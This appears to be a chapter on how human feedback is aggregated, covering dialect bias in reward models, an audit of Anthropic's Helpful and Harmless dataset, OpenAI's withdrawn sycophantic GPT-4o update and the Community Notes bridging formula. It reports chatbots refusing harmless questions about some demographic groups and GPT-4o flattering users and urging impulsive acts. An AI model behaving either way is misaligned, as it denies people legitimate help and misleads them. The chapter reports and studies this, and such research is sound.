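Bias against African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, also affects reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to rewrite both prompts and answers in African American Language and checked whether each model still gave the better answer the higher score. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by four percentage points on average and by seven at most. The fall was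 statistically significant for 12.

Small changes in grammar could reverse a reward model's judgement. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, and the model correctly favoured the answer that refused. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model favoured an answer that supplied the number. A chatbot trained with such a model could be less safe, as well as less helpful, for people who write in this dialect.

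All 17 models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher than the version rewritten in African American Language, usually by a wide margin. Awkward rewriting may partly explain this result, since students who spoke the dialect had rated similar automatic translations at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The pattern disappeared on 2,365 texts written by people, where six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no clear difference. However, these texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models do not normally score.

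Mire and colleagues found that the models also favoured replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. It is unclear whether users would object to this. In a study the researchers cite, speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The lower accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the reward model more often prefers the worse of two answers.

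Training data can also teach a chatbot to treat the mention of a minority as a warning sign. Chehbouni and colleagues audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. For the harmlessness part, Anthropic asked paid workers to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful and then pick the more harmful of two replies. The company deliberately didn't define harm, to get more varied results. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup.

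The researchers read about 4,200 of the replies that counted as more harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, a reward model learns to score even the failed and harmful replies above their alternatives.

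Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part of the dataset, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part. A model can therefore learn to associate some groups with refusing and others with helping. To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models on the helpfulness part alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms. They found that training on the dataset could make models refuse harmless questions about some demographic groups more often than others.

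OpenAI's early moderation classifier made a similar mistake when it labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. In both cases, the error could arise just because the group's name appeared mostly in hostile examples, even if people didn't dislike the group. The audit doesn't show how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 make this error, because the dataset dates from 2022 and the tested models were chosen for their lack of safety training.

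### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot companies can also learn directly from their users, who vastly outnumber paid raters and ask about things that matter to them. But users decide when to give feedback, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down contains even less information than a rating. When Ali and colleagues reduced their five-point scale to two options and dropped the neutral ratings, training lowered toxicity by 0.198 instead of 0.242.

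In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it, because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. OpenAI thought the user feedback had probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour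 agreeable answers.

The company's tests before the release did not catch this. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The group seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

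In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million people a week. In the later account, OpenAI said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

The episode shows that approval is a poor substitute for quality. An angry user may click thumbs-up out of gratitude to a chatbot that agrees with them, then send a message they regret. The click doesn't record what happened afterward. The A/B test could not correct this error because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal.

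The OpenAI episode does not show that feedback suppressed a minority. OpenAI published no breakdown by group or opinion, and the fault it described was too much agreement with each user, so the chatbot would probably have flattered someone with a very unpopular opinion too. The episode also does not prove that thumbs-up data alone caused the problem, since OpenAI blamed a combination of changes and did not publish a test of each one.

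### When a few users supply most of the feedback

A few users can distort a model through their feedback, especially on subjects that hardly anyone else rates. Suppose a company turns users' reactions into paired comparisons and has 100 on some local dispute, split evenly between answers A and B. If ten people then submit five votes each for A, the count becomes 100 to 50, and the reward gap rises from zero to ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the tuned model would favour A by about 1,000 to 1.

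Real training would probably weaken the effect, because a reward model learns from many subjects at once and doesn't fit each dispute exactly. Generalising in this way could also spread the bias to related questions that the ten people never rated.

A company can limit how many votes it counts from each account. This works against ten people who each vote five times, but less well against fifty people who each vote once. It is as hard to tell whether those fifty are part of a campaign as it is with people who send a burst of reports.

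Sincere users can produce the same imbalance without coordinating. If two equally large groups disagree about A and B, and one group gives feedback twice as often, its preferred answer again wins by 2 to 1 in the data and by about 1,000 to 1 in the tuned model. A limit on votes per account would not help if the more active group had more members who clicked. The company would have to estimate how often each group gives feedback and weight the feedback accordingly, which requires knowing something about the users.

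## Bridging algorithms

Bridging algorithms score content by how much agreement it wins among people who usually disagree, rather than by its total support. A company can infer who usually disagrees from past ratings, without asking users about their politics. Community Notes on X is the best-known example of bridging. Its formula prevents a large group from deciding the outcome by numbers alone, but it also lets a smaller group block a correct note. It does little for minorities whose members are scattered across both sides of the main political divide.

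### Writing and rating notes

Volunteers on X, whom the company calls contributors, write short notes that correct a misleading post or add missing context. X launched the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. To join, people need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors can only rate other people's notes. They can start writing notes once their ratings have helped five notes reach a verdict, as Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) explain in *Community Notes*.

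Contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. X shows the note to everyone only if enough contributors with different viewpoints find it helpful. Otherwise the note gets the status "not helpful" or, far more often, "needs more ratings".

Community Notes contributors rate the note, not whether the post is acceptable. A post stays up when a note appears beneath it. A note may fail because contributors thought it was badly sourced, or because they thought the post expressed an opinion and needed no correction. If a cruel post contains no factual claim, there is nothing for them to correct. Meta runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and its *Community Notes* page says that a note does not affect who can see a post and that the programme does not replace moderation. Community Notes therefore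 provides useful evidence about how to combine judgements, but its ratings could not serve directly as labels for a moderation classifier.

### The scoring formula

X's software tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The first term, μ, is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept measures how generously a contributor rates notes. The two factors place contributors and notes on a single scale of viewpoints, with zero in the middle. The product of these factors raises the predicted rating if the contributor and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval left over after the model accounts for viewpoints and generosity, and X normally shows a note only if its intercept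 reaches 0.40.

The software starts with contributors at random positions on the scale and adjusts them until those who rate alike are close together. No one specifies what the scale means. For each note, the calculation amounts to drawing a straight line through a chart, with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings (after subtracting μ and each rater's generosity) up the side. The slope of the line is the note factor, and its height at the middle of the scale is the note intercept. A note that only one side likes has a steep line and a modest height in the middle.

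The software picks the values that give the smallest total of squared error plus a penalty on large values, known as regularisation. In the version that Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) rebuilt for *Two Fault Lines*, the penalty is 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for factors. When a shared viewpoint and a good note would explain the same ratings equally well, the model therefore tends to attribute them to the shared viewpoint. The penalty also keeps the values for notes with few ratings close to zero.

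The live system now includes separate models for newer regions, language groups and certain topics, and it can withhold a note whose factor is 0.5 or above, or -0.5 or below. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), four of whose seven authors work on Community Notes at X, reports that the system also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. But each model still represents a viewpoint as one number.

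### How the more popular note can lose

Suppose μ is 0.2 and 100 equally generous contributors rate two notes. Eighty of them have a factor of +1 and twenty have a factor of −1. This example omits regularisation to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Larger side, "helpful" ratings | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Smaller side, "helpful" ratings | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.70 |
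| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

For note P, the formula has to predict 1 for the larger side and 0 for the smaller one:

0.2 + intercept + factor = 1

0.2 + intercept − factor = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.4 + 2 × intercept = 1, so the intercept is 0.3. On each side, 70% of people approve of Note Q, so viewpoint explains none of its rating and its intercept is 0.7 − μ.

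In this simplified case, the intercept is always the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus μ, so the size of each side does not affect it. If 8,000 people on the larger side liked note P instead of 80, its intercept would still be 0.3. This is how bridging prevents a majority from winning by turning up in greater numbers.

A note can pass this rule with little support from one side. An intercept of 0.40 requires the two sides' approval rates to average 60%, so a note that all 80 people on the larger side like needs only four of the 20 on the smaller side. A note that all 20 people on the smaller side like would pass with 16 of the 80, although 64 of the 100 contributors rejected it and a majority vote would not have shown it.

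### The switch from majority rule

Birdwatch originally showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were positive, so note P, with 80%, would have narrowly missed the threshold. If contributors had split 85 to 15 between the two sides, the same pattern of approval would have been enough. X replaced this rule with bridging on 28 February 2022 and announced the change in early March. It told contributors in a banner that majority rule no longer decided which notes appeared.

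In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. After filtering, they had 4,139 English-language notes from the first period and 4,666 from the second, with about 2,200 raters in each. They fitted the bridging formula to both periods and mapped who tended to rate whose notes favourably.

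Contributors became less divided into two camps, falling from 0.740 to 0.649 on a scale where 1 means two perfectly opposed groups. But they also became more negative, as the share of hostile relationships between raters and authors rose from 32% to 39%. Both changes were larger among raters who had been active in the first period, so the arrival of newcomers can't fully explain them. The negativity may have grown because new contributors earn the right to write notes by matching the final verdict on other people's, and spotting a flaw in a note is easier than checking that its sources support it.

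The study can't show that bridging caused the changes, as Bertani and colleagues acknowledge, because no comparison group kept the old rule. The number of people submitting ratings also doubled. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch. The war may have divided contributors along different lines from earlier American disputes, and that alone could have made the two camps less distinct.

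There is even less evidence that the notes improved. The researchers took 80 notes from each period and asked ten outsiders to judge each one. The share who found a note helpful exceeded the share who didn't by 15.5 percentage points on average before the switch and 28.8 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They drew the notes at random from everything contributors had written, whether or not it had appeared, so the comparison couldn't test whether the new formula was better at choosing which notes to show.

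### How few notes appear

By January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues found that 7.9% were rated helpful and 4.0% not helpful, while 88.1% remained undecided. Andreou and Sirivianos put the published share at 10.85% in June 2026, but they counted only notes with at least five ratings, so the higher figure doesn't show an improvement.

Notes that do appear are often late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours after the original post, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. According to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticism of such delays led X to pilot a new way of combining scores in November 2025.

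Disagreement is only one reason so few notes are published; another is a shortage of ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of X's own team, reports that a note needs about ten ratings to have a realistic chance of publication, and that 54% of undecided notes have fewer. The shortage affects small language communities most. Only 7.76% of notes in Greek script were published, and they had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek share rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall figure. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi remained below it. The low Greek share appears to come from a lack of raters rather than from the formula.

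On heavily rated political posts, disagreement matters more. Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, examined notes written on the day of that year's American election, keeping only posts about the election that had at least one note with more than 100 ratings. Contributors had rated 24 of the 849 notes on these posts helpful, or just under 3%. Many of the posts were opinions or predictions that nobody could fact-check, so some of the other notes rightly failed. A report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which Stewart and colleagues cite, avoided this problem by looking at accurate notes about election misinformation, and found that 74% of them had failed to win enough agreement.

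The published share also varies by subject, from 27.2% for scams to 9.0% for Covid and vaccines, 7.4% for elections and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. People on both sides dislike scams, so notes about them rarely divide people. But the low rates for politics may partly reflect worse notes, since 71% of all notes lean towards their author's side.

Meta's version is harder to assess. In September 2026 the company had fully launched it only in the United States. It was testing it in 16 Latin American countries but had not yet published notes there. Meta's public explanation doesn't include the share of notes that appear.

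### The power to block a correct note

With the numbers in the example, a note that one side unanimously rejects can never score above 0.3, no matter how good its evidence is or how many people on the other side support it. Suppose note P corrects a false claim about a vote count. If the 20 people on the smaller side want to believe the claim, they can keep the correction hidden by rejecting it. But note P could just as well be a partisan jibe that the 80 enjoy and the 20 rightly resent. The ratings are identical in both cases, so the formula has to give both notes the same score.

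Bertani and colleagues describe the central trade-off in bridging as a choice between labelling more content and having broader support for each label. A different threshold would not remove this trade-off. At 0.30, note P would appear, but so would any other note that one side liked unanimously. Above 0.30, either side can block a note.

The notes that get through are mostly accurate, at least on Covid vaccines, the subject researchers have checked most carefully. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on the vaccines entirely accurate. The drawback of the veto is that it keeps other notes from appearing.

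Whether the veto helps a minority depends on who wrote the post. If the post expresses an unpopular opinion, a hostile majority can't attach its rebuttal without winning over some of the people who share the opinion. But people who like a rumour about a small group can also block its correction. In both cases, disagreement among contributors leaves the post without a rebuttal or correction. If a platform used bridging to decide removals, disagreement would likewise leave the post up.

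### Minorities that the scale misses

Everything so far assumes that the people who need protection are at one end of a single scale. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one scale is enough by fitting the formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, then giving each rater and note a position on a second scale as well. The main scale matched left–right politics. Notes about Covid and the war in Ukraine were furthest from the centre of the second scale, which the researchers interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news organisations.

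Adding a scale always improves the fit to existing data, so the researchers tested the second scale on ratings that the model had not seen. It reduced the prediction error by 6.0%, while a third scale reduced it by only another 0.3%. They also estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used those positions to predict ratings of notes about Covid and Ukraine. The second scale improved these predictions more than the first did, so it captured more than an opinion about one topic. It is less certain that the second scale represents trust in institutions, because the researchers had no direct measure of that trust, and part of the scale may reflect region or language.

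Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second scale would not have got the more divisive notes published, because their intercepts were just as low when the researchers used both scales, and X's threshold would still have excluded them. But a single scale does not capture the fact that people at one end of the second scale found these notes helpful. X could use that information to require agreement on both scales, which would hide more notes, or on either one, which would show more. Andreou and Sirivianos do not choose between these options.

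Small religious or ethnic groups have a more basic problem. When their members are split evenly between the two sides, their votes have no more influence than in an ordinary poll. In another invented example, 50 contributors are on the left and 50 on the right, and five on each side belong to the same religious minority. A note misrepresents their religion. Those ten recognise the mistake and object, but everyone else finds the note helpful. Approval is 90% on each side, so with μ at 0.2 the intercept is 0.7 and the note appears. If those ten were instead the only people who recognised that a note was correct, its intercept would be −0.1 and it would stay hidden.

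Adding scales probably wouldn't help such a group much. The software chooses positions that reduce the total error, so it finds the divisions that explain the most ratings, and ten people in a hundred contribute few ratings. The most active contributors also strongly influence where the divisions fall, since the top 1% of raters cast 23.1% of all ratings. Bridging can therefore protect conservatives on a liberal platform, or liberals on a conservative one, but give almost no protection to a minority that is small on both sides.

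### Groups instead of a scale

Polis, an open-source tool for large public consultations, uses a different bridging formula. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. The software sorts them into groups with similar voting records, and then gives each statement a score called group-informed consensus. For each group it calculates:

estimated agreement = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

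It then multiplies the results for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 prevent a few votes from producing an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%.

If Polis treated notes P and Q as statements and put the 80 and the 20 in separate groups, P would score 81/82 × 1/22, or about 0.04, and Q would score 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47. Multiplying the groups' approval rates lowers the score for lopsided support more than averaging them does. A note with 100% approval on one side and 20% on the other gets the same intercept as a note with 60% on both, but in Polis the lopsided statement scores 0.22 and the balanced one 0.35.

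Polis can also find more than two groups, which could help the religious minority in the earlier example. The statement that misrepresented them would score about 0.08 if the software put the minority's ten members in a group of their own, but 0.78 if it split them between left and right. Their protection therefore depends on how the software groups them. It is more likely to group them together if they vote alike on many other statements, and may not do so if they agree only about insults to their religion.

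Recognising every small group would make the veto problem worse. With five groups that each agree 80% of the time, the product is only 0.33, and any one group can bring it close to zero by disagreeing. That may be acceptable in a consultation, where organisers want common ground and can still read the statements that divided people, but it would be harder to accept in a system that selects which corrections the public sees every day.

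### Manufactured agreement

Fake accounts are less useful against bridging than against a vote, because a thousand accounts with the same viewpoint still count as one side. But the software estimates an account's viewpoint only from its ratings. Selvam and colleagues showed in simulations that one organiser could give a set of accounts rating histories that made them look like opponents, then have them all support the same note. They estimated that up to 10.7% of recent notes with below-median scores could pass the threshold with fewer than ten ratings from such accounts.

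This estimate applies only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often, and a note that wrongly appears may attract honest ratings that get it removed. In response to the study, X began calculating a second score from only the ratings it had requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. An organiser can't choose which accounts X will ask, so the attack needs many more accounts.

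The same work showed that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is on the left and likes it. If someone further to the left then rates it "not helpful", the line through the ratings tilts upwards towards the right, and its height in the middle increases. The formula in effect predicts that people on the right would like the note, although none of them have rated it. The requirement for "helpful" ratings from both sides limits this effect.

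Blocking a note is simpler than faking support for one, because it takes raters from only one side. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note corrected a false claim that the channel's owner had posted about Jacqueline Kennedy. It was rated helpful within about three hours and lost that status after about a day. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another. They could not see who had followed the appeal, so other contributors may have caused the note to lose its status.

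Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the formula is vulnerable because, once viewpoints are accounted for, it gives every rater equal influence on a note's score. They propose estimating each rater's quality, which would also reduce the number of ratings needed for a verdict. This would need a way to recognise good raters without rewarding mere conformity.

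### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI programs that propose notes, while human contributors still rate them. Over the following year, the combined number of human and AI notes shown each day rose by 86%. The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, according to Miller and colleagues.

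Past ratings guide the Community Writer at every step:

1. One model predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note and drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of the language model Grok research the remaining posts and draft notes. X trained one of them on what contributors had previously found helpful.
3. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed.
4. Once a note has at least three ratings, another model estimates its chances, taking into account which side the ratings came from, and can delete it.

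X also lets more successful AI writers submit more notes. A writer whose success rate is 10%, after subtracting notes rated not helpful, can submit 50 notes a day, and one whose rate is 20% can submit up to 500.

Li, De and colleagues, some of them from X's team, had proposed this kind of training in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), calling it reinforcement learning from community feedback. It differs from ordinary RLHF in the reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to write note P or note Q, and β, the penalty for departing from the original model, is 0.1. If the reward is the average rating, training makes P about 2.7 times as likely as Q. If the reward is the note intercept, training makes Q about 7.4 times as likely as P. Bridging changes which note becomes more likely, but training still magnifies a small difference in scores.

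The resulting notes can spread agreement in that more posts now carry a correction that both sides accept. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. Miller and colleagues infer from the first figure that contributors saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. Some of them may have intended to write one before they saw the AI's. Without a comparison period or a group of posts closed to AI writers, it isn't possible to say how many human notes the AI replaced.

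The evidence is clearer that the process narrows what the AI itself writes. The largest supply of posts available to AI writers included 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note had succeeded. The Community Writer's first filter cut this to 55.8%, discarding about a quarter of the posts in that supply that people had managed to correct. Some of the discarded posts probably had too few readers to attract ratings, and others may have looked too contentious. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of the posts that passed the filter and submitted notes for only 8,981.

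This selection makes good use of volunteers' time, since the Community Writer produces half of all helpful notes from 22% of the ratings. But it favours corrections that resemble earlier successes. A note explaining a coded threat could fail even if correct. If 20% of raters would recognise the code, there is a 33% chance that none of the first five does, and the software may then delete the note before anyone who understands it has voted. Human contributors can still write about such posts, and their notes often do well on subjects that change quickly or need specialised knowledge. If a developer trained a chatbot on the same scores, with no human writers to cover what it missed, the model would be good at finding words both sides accept, but its training would give little reward for expressing a view that only a few people hold.

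## Weighting raters by agreement with the consensus

Companies that collect judgements from many people usually score those people too, because some click at random to finish sooner, some misunderstand the instructions, and a few try to sabotage the result. The company seldom knows the right answers, so it checks how often each rater agrees with the final outcome and gives less influence to those who often disagree. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this consensus-based auditing. It catches careless raters, but it also undervalues people who notice what others miss, as scoring reporters by their track records does, and it may teach them to keep quiet.

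### Estimating labels and raters together

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method on which much later work builds. It estimates the labels and the raters' reliability from the same set of answers. In the form given in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), it alternates between two calculations, which are steps 2 and 3 here:

1. Start with a guess about each post, such as the majority vote.
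2. Compare each rater's answers with the guesses. Estimate how often the rater calls an abusive post abusive, and how often they call an acceptable post abusive.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each post is abusive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 multiplies how common a label is by each rater's chance of giving the answer they gave if that label were true. The method can work better than a vote when raters make different kinds of mistakes. It can even use the answers of a saboteur who reverses every one, because the estimated rates show the reversal. But it assumes that each post has one true label, so, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) explains, it attributes disagreement to unreliable raters.

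Suppose five people rate 100 posts, of which 40 are openly abusive, 40 are harmless and 20 are coded threats. Four of them don't know the code, and each also makes random mistakes on 10% of posts. The fifth knows the code and never makes a mistake. Because the four outnumber the fifth, the method classes the coded threats as acceptable and arrives at these estimates:

| | Each of the four | The careful rater |
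|---|---|---|
| Calls an abusive post abusive | 90% | 100% |
| Calls an acceptable post abusive | 10% | 33% |
| Agrees with the final labels | 90% | 80% |
| Effect of answering "abusive" on the odds of abuse | × 9 | × 3 |

The method now ranks the best rater as the worst. If the other four all call a coded threat acceptable and the careful rater objects, the method still puts the probability that it is acceptable at 99.97%. The labels alone can't show whether a rater knows the code or mistakes a third of acceptable posts for abuse, because both would produce the same pattern of answers.

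*NUTMEG* (2025) reports the same problem with groups of raters. As the majority and minority disagreed about more items, conventional models became worse at inferring the minority's answers but remained accurate for the majority. The paper's model estimates a separate answer for each group while still identifying spammers. It requires each rater's group as input, so it would not help the careful rater if nobody had recorded the trait that distinguished them from the other raters.

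### When the consensus is the right answer

Cultural consensus theory, which dates from 1986, uses similar calculations for a different purpose, to find out what a group believes. The group's shared answer is therefore correct by definition. The model estimates that answer as an average weighted by each person's "competence", which it estimates from how close they come to the shared answer. The version for numerical ratings separates consistent bias from error, so someone who always scores a point too high can still count as competent.

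Gürkan and Suchow (2022), in *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities*, applied the theory to 173,331 ratings from r/truerateme, a Reddit forum where members score the attractiveness of faces on a strict common scale. They added votes and moderators' warnings to the model as evidence of competence, assuming that moderators knew the consensus well. Newcomers who were already close to the consensus tended to stay longer, and experienced members were closer to it than beginners. The researchers could not tell whether members had learnt the scale or those who disagreed had left.

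Measuring competence this way makes sense on a forum whose purpose is to apply a shared scale. It is much less useful for judging harm, because it measures how well people know what the group would answer. Someone who recognises a coded threat may be right to object to it, even if they know that most people would call it harmless.

### How Community Notes scores its raters

Community Notes has used agreement with the outcome in two ways. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the software scores the notes, checks whose ratings matched the verdicts, and then scores the notes again without the ratings of people who matched too rarely. Each contributor's score is:

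(ratings that matched − 10 × "helpful" ratings given to harassing notes) / ratings that count

The minimum is 0.66, so a rater with ten eligible ratings needs at least seven matches. Only ratings made before the verdict count, so raters can't copy a known result. The stated aims are to improve the scoring and make manipulation harder.

This rule is milder than checking people against a majority vote, because the verdicts come from the bridging formula and undecided notes don't count. Contributors can usually reject a note that only the other side likes without hurting their score, because the note will probably remain undecided. The rule is harder on a small religious group split between left and right, like the one in the earlier example. Its members get a mismatch whenever they object to a misleading note that both sides approve.

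In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), polarised and biased raters caused much the same pattern of errors whether the filter was on or off. The filter therefore seems to do little about bias. It may still stop some sabotage, which this comparison did not cover.

Agreement also affects who may write notes. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn this right by rating notes. Twitter tied it to a "Rating Impact" score, which rises when a rating matches a note's eventual verdict and falls when it doesn't.

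### What happened after September 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues studied the effects of this rule using public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023, split at 1 October 2022. X doesn't publish its estimates of contributors' viewpoints, so they reconstructed them by running X's scoring code on the ratings up to each week. They called the larger side of the viewpoint scale the majority and the smaller side the minority.

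After the change, the minority's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Raters' viewpoints also predicted their ratings less well. In a fixed group of 1,202 raters, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

The researchers also compared controversial notes with others, defining "controversial" either by topic or by how strongly a note divided raters. The table shows the share of posts with a note that raters eventually found helpful.

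| Definition | Controversial, before | Controversial, after | Other, before | Other, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By topic | 6.1% | 12.6% | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| By division among raters | 14.3% | 8.0% | 13.1% | 26.5% |

Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which probably explains much of the rise. When the researchers defined controversy by topic, controversial notes appeared more often than before but gained less than other notes. Their share fell outright only when the researchers used division among raters instead, or used language models to sort the topics.

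The sorting by topic was rough. The main topic classifier couldn't assign a topic to 64% of the notes, and its topics matched the language models' topics on only about 11% of the notes that both had classified. The researchers' list of controversial topics included the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo but left out climate change.

Minority raters also seem to have moved away from controversial notes. The share of their ratings that went to such notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. They did not rate fewer notes overall, so they may have been choosing safer ones.

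### Changed behaviour or a changed crowd

The minority's share could also have fallen because different people joined. To check this, Alimohammadi and colleagues compared people who had been rating before October with those who started between October and January. Over those months, the minority share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among the early raters but hardly changed among the newcomers, from 50.3% to 49.5%. Because newcomers were more likely than existing raters to be on the minority side, their arrival should have raised the minority's share. With X's 2025 scoring code, however, the share among early raters fell by only three percentage points.

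The timing fits poorly with the researchers' explanation. The new requirement applied at first only to new contributors, and Twitter extended it to everyone on 21 December, as BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) reported. The early raters moved more than the newcomers, even though for most of the period they didn't have to earn the right to write notes. They may have cared about their scores anyway or expected the rule to reach them. Newcomers may have conformed from their first rating, which would leave no change to measure.

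A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes that autumn. In the same announcement, Twitter said it would admit more contributors and show notes to more people. Notes became visible to all American users on 6 October, according to Nieman Lab (2022). Elon Musk bought the company later that month, and the midterm elections followed in November. Comparing controversial notes with others controls for events that affected both equally, but an election mainly affects political notes. The software also places people on the viewpoint scale relative to one another, so someone's position can shift when the crowd changes, even if they rate exactly as before.

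The weaker link between viewpoint and rating could be an improvement, since contributors may have started to judge notes by their quality instead of by which side they support, as Twitter intended. Twitter said in December that the requirement had greatly improved average note quality, but its post gave no figures.

But the scoring formula's average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76%, when it should have fallen if raters had simply come to agree about quality. An influx of raters and notes with short histories could also have caused the rise. Conformity is a plausible explanation for the whole pattern, but this study can't establish that the rule caused it.

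### How conformity would distort the scores

Alimohammadi and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a contributor who wants to be honest but expects a penalty for disagreeing:

reported rating = ρ × private judgement + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

The weight ρ is between 0 and 1 and, in the model, is lower for more controversial notes. Suppose a contributor privately rates a note 1 but expects the verdict to be 0. They report 0.8 if ρ is 0.8, and 0.3 if ρ is 0.3. X offers only three answers, so these numbers represent how strongly the contributor leans towards "helpful".

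The researchers prove that the formula finds each note's true helpfulness, given enough ratings, if everyone is honest (ρ = 1) and the model's other assumptions hold. If people conform, the formula settles on the wrong value for at least one note, however many ratings there are.

Conformity also makes the minority look smaller than it is. Suppose the average viewpoint is +0.2, on the majority side, and conformity has a weight of 20%. A contributor whose true viewpoint is −0.04 would appear at 0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.008, just inside the majority. These effects on the scores follow from the model's assumption that contributors conform.

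### Weighting raters by stability

As an alternative, Alimohammadi and colleagues propose trusting raters who are predictable, whether or not they agree with the outcome:

1. Fit the usual Community Notes formula, which estimates each rater's viewpoint and generosity.
2. Subtract the predicted rating from each actual rating. The difference is called a residual.
3. Average the squares of each rater's residuals.
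4. Fit the formula again, weighting each rater by 1 divided by that average.

Suppose the formula predicts that a dissenter will rate popular notes at about 0.1, and the dissenter rates them 0. The residuals are about 0.1, so the dissenter's weight is 1/0.1² = 100. An erratic rater whose ratings are typically 0.5 away from the prediction has a weight of 1/0.5² = 4. The dissenter therefore has 25 times as much influence as the erratic rater, despite regularly disagreeing with the majority.

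The researchers tested the method on about a year of ratings up to June 2024, using each week's estimates to predict the next week's ratings. Compared with the standard formula, the average error fell by 5.73% and the median error by 27.99%, so typical predictions improved much more than the worst ones. The researchers expect better predictions to lead to faster verdicts, which would matter because notes reduce reposts much more when they appear early. They didn't measure whether notes would have appeared sooner or whether the chosen notes would have been more accurate.

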